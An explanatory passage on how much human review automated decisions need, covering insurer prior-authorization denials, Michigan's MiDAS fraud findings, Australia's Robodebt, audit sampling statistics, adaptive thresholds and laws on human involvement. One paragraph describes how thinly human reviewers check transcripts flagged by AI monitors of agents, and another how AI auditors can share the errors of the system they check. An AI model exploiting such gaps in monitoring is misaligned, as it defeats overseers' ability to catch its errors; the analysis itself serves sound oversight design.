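*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, initially denied prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before a treatment. Post-acute care is care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation facility or long-term hospital after an ordinary hospital stay.

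| Denial rate | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Medicare's regulators saw only the first row, because insurers did not have to report denials by type of care. The average did not show the ninefold increase for nursing facilities, much as selective risk can be low even when the marginal error rate is high.

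The increase came as UnitedHealthcare handed these requests to naviHealth and tested ways to automate parts of the process. In early 2021 an internal committee learned that one model had made reviews faster and increased denials. Clinicians still made the denials, and according to the minutes, the extra ones were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model made reviewers more accurate, but the minutes don't show whether anyone also looked for evidence in the patients' favor.

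The timing does not prove that software caused the rise. UnitedHealth's lawyers gave the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and the judge accepted it. Yet in June 2024 UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation facilities and 71% of requests for long-term hospitals, compared with 41% and 42% at smaller insurers, according to MedCity News (2026). At Humana, denials for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The Senate subcommittee found no evidence that predictive software was responsible, but it did find training sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and taught staff how to explain denials. An insurer can therefore raise its denial rate through the instructions it gives staff, without automation.

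Appeals give a better idea of how many denials were wrong. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). In June 2024 these insurers denied 12% of requests for a nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials they appealed. So for every 1,000 requests, the insurers issued 120 denials and reversed about 21 of the roughly 22 that were appealed. About 98 denials went unchallenged.

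About 17% of all denials were wrong if every unchallenged denial was right, and 95% were wrong if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The true figure is probably in between, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals may also reflect documents that the insurer did not have the first time. naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. If reviewers had carefully read complete files, they should not have lost nearly every appeal.

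Denials have continued to rise at some insurers. Humana denied 6.3% of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

### Automatic approvals at CVS

Software can also decide claims without a person and do little harm to patients if it can only approve them. By late 2022 CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of requests for stays in hospitals and other facilities, where a wrong approval costs more. CVS told the Senate subcommittee that its software could not issue a final denial.

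In 2019 CVS tested a model for approving stays, using past requests that its staff had already decided, and compared two thresholds. Under the stricter one, the model approved a request only if the saving in reviewers' time exceeded the expected cost of approving a request that staff would have refused. Under the looser one, it kept approving requests until the savings and losses were about equal. The stricter threshold had a "mistake" rate of 1.5% and saved $3.6 million, while the looser one had a rate of 2.1% and lost more than $400,000.

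CVS favored the stricter threshold, as Chow's rule would recommend. It tested the model on cases with known decisions and suggested automating least where mistakes were most expensive. For post-acute care, where the mistake rate was 5.2%, it suggested approving only 2% of requests automatically. CVS had reason to be careful because it pays for these errors itself. But it counted an approval as a mistake if its own staff would have refused the request, and insurers reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal. Some of the "mistakes" may therefore have been approvals of care that patients were entitled to.

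Faster approvals did not necessarily give reviewers more time for hard cases. CVS projected that in 2019 its Medicare Advantage division would receive 16% more requests for procedures while its clinical team shrank from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests.

CVS saved much more by denying hospital stays than it expected to save by automating approvals. In 2022 it estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of such stays had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. A reviewer who finds a reason to refuse an expensive stay therefore saves the insurer far more than the reviewer's wages. CVS also dropped a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Cost pressure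 can lead health insurers to keep human review of expensive requests, but for the wrong purpose of finding reasons to deny them.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than the insurers and let software accuse claimants of fraud without human review. Previously, when a claimant's account of their work differed from an employer's, agency staff investigated and decided whether the claimant had lied. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could do both without staff.

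A federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to online accounts they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. The penalties went into a fund that helped pay the agency's running costs, so the agency benefited financially from fraud findings and risked little if they were wrong.

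MiDAS had no way to mark a case as uncertain. It treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of guilt, although people who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to check their accounts. A program that deferred uncertain cases to people would have sent the unanswered questionnaire to a member of staff, who might have telephoned the claimant.

Claimants' lawyers, a 2015 federal lawsuit and questions from federal officials brought the problem to light. The agency stopped making fraud findings without human review that year. It then re-examined 22,427 of the automated findings and reversed 93% of them. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings made with some human involvement.

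These figures measure how often MiDAS's fraud accusations were wrong, not its error rate on all claims. Some of the people it accused had been overpaid because of an honest mistake. Involving a person did not make the process reliable, since 44% of those accusations were still wrong. The 85% error rate without a person suggests that people prevented many errors, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

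### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar change on a much larger scale. People on welfare benefits reported their income every two weeks, and the department compared these reports with annual figures from the tax office. When the two disagreed, staff could ask employers for payslips to check what the person had earned in each period. The department had enough staff to pursue only about 20,000 cases a year, according to a 2017 report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government.

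The automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with a pilot in 2015 and went online in 2016. The department planned about 783,000 interventions for the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times the earlier number, and the government had already budgeted for savings of well over A$1 billion. Reviewing so many cases in the old way would have required an enormous staff. The department instead asked the people concerned to explain the difference themselves, if necessary with payslips several years old. If they did not, the system divided their annual income evenly among the fortnights.

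This calculation is wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 a fortnight as unreported income during the benefit period and calculate a debt. MiDAS made the same kind of mistake by spreading employer-reported quarterly wages across individual weeks.

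The department could have measured the error rate of averaging in advance by checking it against the payslips its staff had collected in thousands of earlier investigations. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that debts based on averaging would not be lawful.

Complaints became national news within months of the full launch, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals began to rule that averaging could not prove a debt. Those rulings were not public. An appeal would have led to a public decision, but the department did not appeal. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped relying on averages alone.

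When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. These figures measure debts that had no legal basis. They are not an error rate, because some of the people may have been overpaid. In 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims another A$475 million.

### Gradual loosening and abrupt removal

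Michigan and Australia each removed human checks in a single redesign with a known start date, so neither is a case of coverage creep through many small steps. Rasmussen's theory of gradual drift explains them poorly, as does the idea that an organization slowly gets used to errors. Both agencies also continued through a surge in complaints, whereas Vaughan's account suggests that a sudden change would prompt a quick reaction. A better explanation is that the errors harmed the people wrongly accused, while the agencies expected to gain money.

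The naviHealth target looks much more like drift. Managers narrowed the permitted difference from 3% to less than 1% in a year, while the formal procedure stayed the same. PxDx falls between drift and deliberate change. Cigna introduced it deliberately to save money, but could then extend it one procedure at a time, as it did with the nerve test. Each addition affected a small number of cheap claims and needed no new decision about whether doctors should read the files.

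An abrupt removal of human review leaves traces in budgets, contracts and the number of decisions, so an auditor can compare the months before and after it. The Australian plan to go from 20,000 cases to 783,000 was proof that staff could no longer investigate each one. If review is loosened gradually, there may be no sudden change in these records, and an auditor would have to track over several years the time per case, the reviewers' targets and the share of decisions they change.

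### Surveys of insurers and the Medicare pilot

US state regulators have tried to learn how common automated decisions are by asking insurers. In the survey described earlier, 84% of insurers reported using AI or machine learning for something, but only a few reported using it to deny prior authorizations on individual plans. If their answers are accurate, insurers leave most denials to people, which is consistent with what UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS told the Senate.

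But the answers depend on how insurers describe their own systems. Cigna could truthfully report that a doctor signs every PxDx denial, and because it says PxDx is not an algorithm, it might leave the system out of a survey about AI. UnitedHealth could likewise report that nH Predict does not deny claims. A survey would be more informative if it asked for the median time a doctor spends on a denial and how often the doctor disagrees with the software's recommendation. A median of one second would be hard to defend, though neither number proves that a review was good.

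Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization, but in January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began testing it there with AI tools. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers a limited set of services, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some knee operations, in six states. Technology companies screen the requests, and a clinician must make any denial.

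CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. In its early years, naviHealth similarly offered to manage patients' care for insurers and share the savings. Under such a contract, a wrongful denial that nobody appeals counts as a saving, and every extra minute a clinician spends on a file costs the company money. Requiring a clinician does not remove that incentive. Much will depend on whether CMS itself checks a sample of the denials, including those that patients and doctors never challenge.

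## Minimum review rates and random audits of automated decisions

An operator can set a minimum review rate, which is a fixed share or number of cases that people must examine however confident the system is. This would make checks like the one CMS could run on unchallenged denials a permanent practice. It lets the operator keep finding the system's errors, because reviewers keep producing correct answers for cases that would otherwise have none. It also keeps a team that knows the work and could review more cases if the system got worse.

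A minimum review rate doesn't determine where the operator should set the threshold. In the example with a million cases, an operator who bore all the damage from errors sent 30% of cases to people, and one who bore a fifth of it sent 5%. A 5% minimum would have changed nothing for the second operator. If a better model later made fewer errors than the reviewers in every group, a 30% minimum would force the first operator to pay for 300,000 reviews that made decisions worse.

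An operator can also meet a minimum review rate with reviews that reveal little. The second operator's 50,000 reviews all went to the hardest cases, so they don't measure errors among the 950,000 cases that the machine decided. AI companies have the same gap when they monitor their own AI agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most 0.0001% of the activity. They could read ten times as many flagged transcripts and still not know how often the monitors miss a problem.

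### Four ways to choose the cases

A fixed percentage review rate is easy to state and verify, and it makes the review team grow with the business. But the strength of an audit depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly on their share of the total. One percent of the transcripts at Anthropic would be 500,000 to a million a week, while one percent of a small insurer's claims might be a few dozen. A fixed count gives every operator equally strong evidence, but it does less to preserve the review team when volume grows, and the operator has to raise it when the system starts handling a new language or product.

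Either kind of minimum can be a random audit, in which people review cases drawn by chance from all those the system decided alone. Auditors can also sample more heavily just beyond the threshold, as U.S. Bank did in its below-threshold tests. The choice matters for the insurer in the earlier example. After loosening its threshold, it paid 8,000 medium-score and 90,000 low-score claims automatically each year, and it didn't notice when fraud in the medium group doubled from 5% to 10%. The table shows how many frauds 2,000 audits a year would find on average.

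| How the insurer spends 2,000 audits | Frauds found in year 2 | Frauds found in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all automatic payments | 17 | 26 |
| 1,000 medium-score and 1,000 low-score claims | 55 | 105 |
| All on medium-score claims | 100 | 200 |

The purely random audit shows that some automatic payments are fraudulent, but a rise from 17 to 26 cases could easily be chance. The other two make the doubling obvious. The third would miss the fraud, however, if fraudsters learned to get low scores. The split sample covers both groups, and the insurer can still estimate the total by weighting each group by its size. In year 3 that gives 10% of 8,000 plus 0.5% of 90,000, or 1,250 fraudulent payments. The insurer must record each claim's chance of being picked, or the weights will be wrong.

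Targeting is even more useful when the purpose is to find and correct errors. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method that scores how much bias affected each hiring decision. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the highest scores found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. But an operator who reviews only the highest-scoring decisions will miss any harm that the method scores too low. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a compromise for research done by AI. Auditors get a fixed budget and wide discretion over what to examine, but they choose a portion at random to track trends.

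### How many cases an audit needs

If auditors check a random sample of n automated decisions and the true error rate is p, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases, so an operator needs about that many cases without an error to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error rule out error rates above 3/n. If the sample contains one error, the operator needs about 4,740 cases to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

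Small audits can miss large problems. In the example with a million cases, the machine got 3.2% of its cases wrong at 95% coverage. A 1% audit of those 950,000 automated cases would check 9,500 and turn up about 305 errors. A 1% audit of 5,000 automated cases would check only 50, and at the same error rate, the chance that those 50 contain no error is 0.968^50, or about one in five. Small audits are enough where failure is common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if a quarter of the projects in an AI research program would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one.

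Separate guarantees for each language, product or type of harm require checking far more cases. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, consider an operator who wants to show that no more than 10% of automated decisions are wrong, when the true rate is 5%. To have an 80% chance of showing this, the operator must check 179 cases for one group, or 450 per group for 50 groups, which is 22,500 in all. If the true rate is 9%, close to the limit, the operator must check 13,407 cases per group. Merging groups reduces the number of checks but can hide a group that the system treats badly, so Priye and colleagues advise keeping legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups separate.

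These calculations assume that auditors are always right. If they miss 30% of errors, as the radiologists did with cancers, ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 4,280 cases in which they find no errors. Auditors' mistakes can also make a machine seem less accurate than it is. In the example, reviewers got 2% of the easy cases wrong and the machine got 0.5% wrong. If each case has only two possible answers, a reviewer would disagree with the machine on about 2.5% of them and would be wrong in four out of five of those disagreements. Auditors who could overrule the machine immediately would therefore introduce more errors than they corrected. Operators should send disagreements to a second, more careful reviewer before changing a decision or counting an error.

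### Dodge's plan for checking more when errors appear

A fixed audit costs the same whether the machine is doing well or badly. Factories solved a similar problem long ago. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for goods that come off a production line one at a time. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out its two steps:

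1. Check every item until i in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen at random. On finding a defect, return at once to checking everything.

If the error rate p is stable and inspectors correct every error they find, the long-run share of items checked is

share checked = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The table shows the result for f = 5% and i = 50. The last column is the share of all items that leave the process with an undetected error.

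| Error rate | Share checked | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 41% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.9% |

At a 1% error rate, a period of full checks lasts 65 items on average and a period of sampling lasts 2,000. At 5%, full checks last 240 items and sampling lasts 400. Undetected errors never exceed about 3%, because beyond that point the extra checks catch more errors than the process adds. An operator with a more accurate system can get a similar increase in checking at lower error rates by requiring a longer clean run. With a required run of 500 items (i = 500), the share checked is 8% at an error rate of 0.1% and 39% at 0.5%.

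In a deferral system, an operator could run the plan separately for each range of confidence scores. Errors in one range would then bring back full review only in that range.

The 3% limit depends on a stable error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one. Under the formula that Hryniewicz gives, that limit is 27% for f = 5% and i = 50. A process reaches it only if errors arrive exactly when inspectors are sampling rather than checking every item. Nobody times errors this way on a production line, but fraudsters do probe for what gets through. Ordinary deterioration also takes time to detect. If the error rate jumps to 5% during sampling, inspectors find the first error after 400 items on average, and about 19 others have escaped by then.

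The plan also needs staff who can take on extra work at short notice. An operator with 10,000 automated cases a day would check about 800 at a 1% error rate and more than 4,000 at 5%. Hryniewicz considers the frequent switching between sampling and full checks the plan's weakest point and describes many attempts to reduce it. In a 1951 version by Dodge and Torrey, inspectors return to full checks only if they find a second defect soon after the first. This avoids full checks after isolated defects but protects less well against sudden deterioration, so in a further version inspectors also check the next four items after the first defect. A 1955 plan lowers the sampling rate in stages while results stay good. In a stricter plan from 1975, each defect found during full checks lengthens the clean run required to end them. With an initial run of 50, full checks would eventually become permanent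 at an error rate of 2% or more.

### Moving the threshold when spot checks find errors

Dodge's plan ignores confidence scores within each stream of cases. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with a confidence threshold. A person reviews every case below the threshold, and each case above it has a small, constant chance of a spot check. Errors found in spot checks raise the threshold, so more cases go to people, while errors found below the threshold lower it slightly.

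The size of these moves depends on what share of the machine's errors may go unreviewed. If the limit is 10% and the spot-check rate is 5%, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17 steps, while an error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. The first move is much larger because each error found in a 5% spot check stands for about 20 errors, of which 19 got through. The moves cancel out when people find 170 errors below the threshold for each one found above it. Then 19 of every 190 errors escape, which matches the 10% limit.

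Unlike most statistical guarantees, this one holds even if the cases change or the confidence scores are poor. But it covers only the long-run average, and it takes effect slowly when errors are rare. If each step moves the threshold by 0.01, the guarantee is accurate to within one percentage point only after about 12,000 errors, or 1.2 million cases for a system with a 1% error rate.

The effect of a limit also depends on how errors are measured. In the example with a million cases, 7.7% of the machine's errors escaped review at 70% coverage and 34% at 85%, so a 10% limit would have kept coverage near the right level. But if a machine made only ten errors in a million cases, the same limit would require people to catch nine of them, which could mean reviewing most of the million. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that limits errors as a share of all cases instead, which allows more automation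 as the machine improves.

The method also assumes that auditors never miss an error. Suppose they catch everything below the threshold but miss 30% of the errors in spot checks, where errors are rare. The share of errors that escape would then settle at about 14%, although the operator's records would show 10%.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

Other methods set the threshold in advance so that the error rate stays below a stated limit. The thresholds in the photograph experiment came from one of these. Geifman and El-Yaniv set limits on selective risk from 1% to 6%, each to hold with 99.9% confidence. Their method sorts about 5,000 checked images by the network's confidence. For each threshold it tries, it calculates the highest error rate that is plausible given the errors found, and it searches for the loosest threshold that keeps this rate below the limit. On new images,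 the error rate stayed within the limit every time. It was 1.5% with a limit of 2%, for instance.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so the network met its limit at the loosest setting even though it got about half of the newly accepted images wrong.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that gives a similar guarantee with simple arithmetic. The operator takes n checked cases, counts the errors the system would have made alone at a given threshold, and adds one for safety. The threshold passes if this total, divided by n + 1, is within the limit. With 1,000 checked cases and a limit of 1%, the system may make nine errors. With fewer than 99 cases, the threshold fails even if the system makes no errors, so people must review everything. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, so it is weaker than a limit that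 holds with 99.9% confidence.

The original version works only if a stricter threshold can never increase the measured loss. Errors as a share of all cases meet this condition, but selective risk, which is errors as a share of the cases the system decides, does not. If a system makes five errors in 100 decisions and a stricter threshold leaves it with four errors in 50, its selective risk rises from 5% to 8% even though it makes fewer errors. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to measures that can rise in this way. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers a separate method for each of the two measures and lets errors differ in cost, which would suit an insurer whose wrong payments range from $50 to $50,000.

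A system can meet a guarantee of few errors by deferring almost every case. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore jointly covers the error rate, the share of cases the system accepts and the net value of using it. These guarantees don't protect the cases that go to people. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explicitly gives no guarantee for those cases and leaves them to a fallback such as human review. An operator could therefore hold a valid certificate for its automated decisions while its reviewers rushed through the rest.

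### When the cases change

These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the checked ones. Suppose the insurer had set a limit of 1% on fraud among automatic payments. Its looser threshold would have met that limit in year 2, at 0.87%, but exceeded it in year 3, at 1.28%, even though the threshold hadn't changed. Such a change in the cases is called distribution shift, and it "tends to break all guarantees", according to *Conformal Thinking* (2026).

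The method in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) stays valid as an operator adds checked cases, and it can correct for a change in the mix of cases if the operator knows how much more or less common each kind has become. That correction doesn't help when fraudsters make their claims look like honest ones. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studied software that decides which possible equipment failures on a power grid can skip a detailed safety check. As the load on the grid changed, neither a fixed threshold nor one that adapted to observed outcomes could guarantee safety. The paper proposes auditing a fresh sample from current conditions.

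A random audit needs a large enough sample to detect changes, and it may show that people need to review many more cases. In an experiment by Priye and colleagues, a monitor that had made 2,000 checks detected a small change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time. When the change was twice as large, a threshold based on fresh answers met the target again but cut coverage roughly in half. When it was four times as large, no threshold met the target, so the system had to defer every case. An operator that has dismissed most of its reviewers can't easily handle the additional deferred cases.

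Deng's fraud-screening rule accounts for changing error rates by discounting old evidence. The operator declares how fast the error rate might be rising, and the rule adds that allowance to the measured rate for each day of the evidence's age. If the allowance is 2.5% of the error limit per day, it reaches the full limit after 40 days and automation has to stop. On one payment dataset, the rule automated 84.4% of cases with no allowance but only 5.4% with this one. But declaring too low a rate is dangerous. In a stress test, the rule approved unsafe automation up to 61% of the time when the declared rate of change was half the true rate, compared with about 4% when it was correct.

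### What an audit costs

A random audit is cheap for a large operator. In the example, 3,000 audits at $2 each would cost $6,000, or 1.2% of the $500,000 the operator saved by raising coverage to 95%. Careful audits cost more than ordinary reviews, but even at $20 each they would cost only 12% of the saving. An operator with only 5,000 cases would have to review most of them to complete 3,000 audits. Small operators may have to accept weaker evidence, pool their audits with other operators that use the same software, or automate less.

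Audits can also reduce the total amount of human review by providing evidence of where automation is safe. In Deng's tests on online payments, people had to review 27.0% of cases in total when the audit rate was 5%, but 23.2% when it was 10%, because the smaller audit gave too little evidence to automate as many cases. At higher rates, the extra audits added more review than they saved, and the total rose to 29.5% at an audit rate of 20% and 37.6% at 30%. The best rate differed between datasets, so a single percentage for every operator would be too low for some and too high for others.

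### Hurried reviewers and AI auditors

A minimum review rate that only counts reviews gives operators a reason to rush them. Cigna's doctors signed every PxDx denial, so that process would have met a 100% minimum. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that build and test software, proposes checks on the reviewers. Operators can plant known errors and track how many the reviewers catch, compare the time reviewers take with the time available, and have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

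They can also compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. In the example, the machine was wrong on 30% of cases in the hardest group. If reviewers overruled it on only 3% of those cases, they would be missing at least nine in ten of its errors. This test requires an independent estimate of the machine's error rate, which can come from a small sample of slow, careful reviews.

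AI auditors don't tire, and an operator can afford to have them check every decision. But they may make the same mistakes as the system they check, which is also a risk when Meta uses AI to measure violations. Suppose a system decides 100,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. A second model flags 2,000 cases for people to review, including 600 of the errors. That is an excellent use of 2,000 reviews, but 400 errors remain among the 98,000 cases on which the models agree. An operator that assumes those decisions are correct will count none of these errors. A random human audit of 3,000 of those cases would find about 12.

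*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) similarly warns that agreement among models doesn't by itself control risk, and that operators must first measure how well agreement predicts the right answer. If an AI auditor proves more accurate than people on an independent set of answers, it can reasonably take over most of the auditing. People would then need to check only enough of its work to notice if it was no longer more accurate than they are.

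### Fixed or adaptive minimums

A fixed minimum is easy for a regulator or board to verify, and a manager can't get it lowered by pointing to a good quarter. But someone has to choose the number in advance, and managers may come to treat it as the right amount of review. Adaptive rules direct review to where errors appear and let the machine decide more cases as it improves. They suit cases in which people's advantage over the machine is shrinking, because reviewers can be freed after good results without a new decision each time.

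But an adaptive rule gives the operator a reason not to find errors. Under Dodge's plan with a 1% error rate, each error found while sampling triggers an average of 65 more reviews, which cost $130 in the example. At a 5% rate, it triggers 240 reviews, which cost $480. A manager who pays for those reviews would save money by recording a doubtful decision as acceptable. A fixed audit costs the same whatever the auditors find. Adaptive rules also have more settings that a manager under pressure could loosen, such as the length of the clean run or the allowance for change.

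An adaptive rule works best alongside a fixed number of random audits, because it can use the audit results to set the threshold for review. The number of audits doesn't fall when the results are good. Gibbs and colleagues include a version of this by keeping their spot-check rate constant. If a machine became better than people at every kind of case, the operator in the example could stop all other reviews, keep only the 3,000 audits (0.3% of cases), and still notice if the error rate rose.

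### Who controls the audit

No formula helps if managers can cancel the audit, as managers at U.S. Bank did when its below-threshold tests gave bad results. The person who draws the sample and judges the answers should therefore not be responsible for the cost of review. The auditor should also have a budget that the operating managers can't cut and report directly to the board or a regulator. The sample should come from cases already decided, so that nobody can take special care with the audited ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinize it and what result triggers action. The last item matters because U.S. Bank had test results for years but no rule that forced it to act on them.

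Cancelling an audit should also cost the operator money. Under Deng's rule with an allowance for change, an operator that stops auditing gradually loses permission to automate because its evidence gets too old. The cases then go back to people, which is expensive. This reverses the usual incentive to cut audits, provided that someone outside the operation sets the allowance. If the operator could set it to zero, old evidence would never expire.

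Publishing thresholds would let outsiders see when an operator loosens them, which they can't see from TikTok's reports. But publishing some thresholds would help people avoid detection. Criminals who know the sum above which transfers are flagged can stay below it. A published cut-off on a risk score is less useful to fraudsters because they can't see their own scores, though they may learn by trial and error what gets through. Operators could give regulators the exact settings and publish the date of each change, the coverage before and after it, and the error rate that auditors measured among the newly automated cases.

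## Legal duties to keep people in automated decisions

The law requires some human review, which puts it outside an operator's control. Some laws give the affected person a right to human involvement, some require a person at one stage of the process, and others regulate how operators design, document or report on their systems.

| Law | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No significant decision made solely by software, with exceptions | Since 2018 |
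| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Human intervention on request after an automated decision | Since February 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Staff supervision of decisions on users' complaints | Since 2023–24 |
| California SB 1120 | A clinician's decision before any denial on medical grounds | Since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
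| Digital Services Act, Articles 15 and 42 | Published figures on automation, errors and staff | Since 2023–24 |
| New York, Part 504 | Documented thresholds, funding and staff for monitoring transactions | Since January 2017 |

### A right to human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead.

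Two court rulings from 2023 make it risky for an operator to try to avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. In the first case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that it had not shown their role was more than symbolic. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. If a bank clerk almost always refuses applicants with low scores, the clerk's involvement may therefore make no legal difference.

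Article 22 of the GDPR does little about harm that an automated system fails to catch. A customer can challenge an automatic refusal, but a scam victim has no right to have a person review the payment the system let through. An operator can therefore cut human review of approvals without affecting anyone's rights under Article 22.

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Operators can now generally make significant decisions without a person, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

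These safeguards apply if a decision had "no meaningful human involvement". For involvement to be meaningful, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This must happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The consultation on the draft closed on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

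The ICO's test comes close to requiring effective review, though it sets no minimum time per case. But an operator that finds real review too expensive can lawfully save money by declaring its decisions automated and reviewing them only on request. Suppose it refuses 100,000 applications a year and 5% of those applicants ask for a human review, the rate at which Cigna expected appeals. The number of reviews would fall from 100,000 to 5,000.

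The same Act has different rules for law enforcement. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, the definition of an automated decision is much narrower and covers only processes without "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would probably fall outside that definition even if the reviewing officer had one second per case and accepted everything.

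### Complaints and medical denials

The Digital Services Act lets users complain when a platform removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Supervision could mean reading each complaint or overseeing software that settles thousands of them.

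According to eucrim, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and platforms reversed around 30% of them. Reading each complaint for one minute would take 2.75 million hours, or roughly 860 people working full time for two years, which the large platforms together could manage. Ten minutes each would require about 8,600 people, so the cost of complying with Article 20(6) depends mainly on how thorough the review has to be.

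No published decision appears to have settled how much a human reviewer has to read. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain themselves or provide evidence, but that finding concerned only what users could submit.

California's stricter SB 1120 allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires them to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law therefore sets a minimum review rate of 100% for these decisions, but software can still approve requests by itself.

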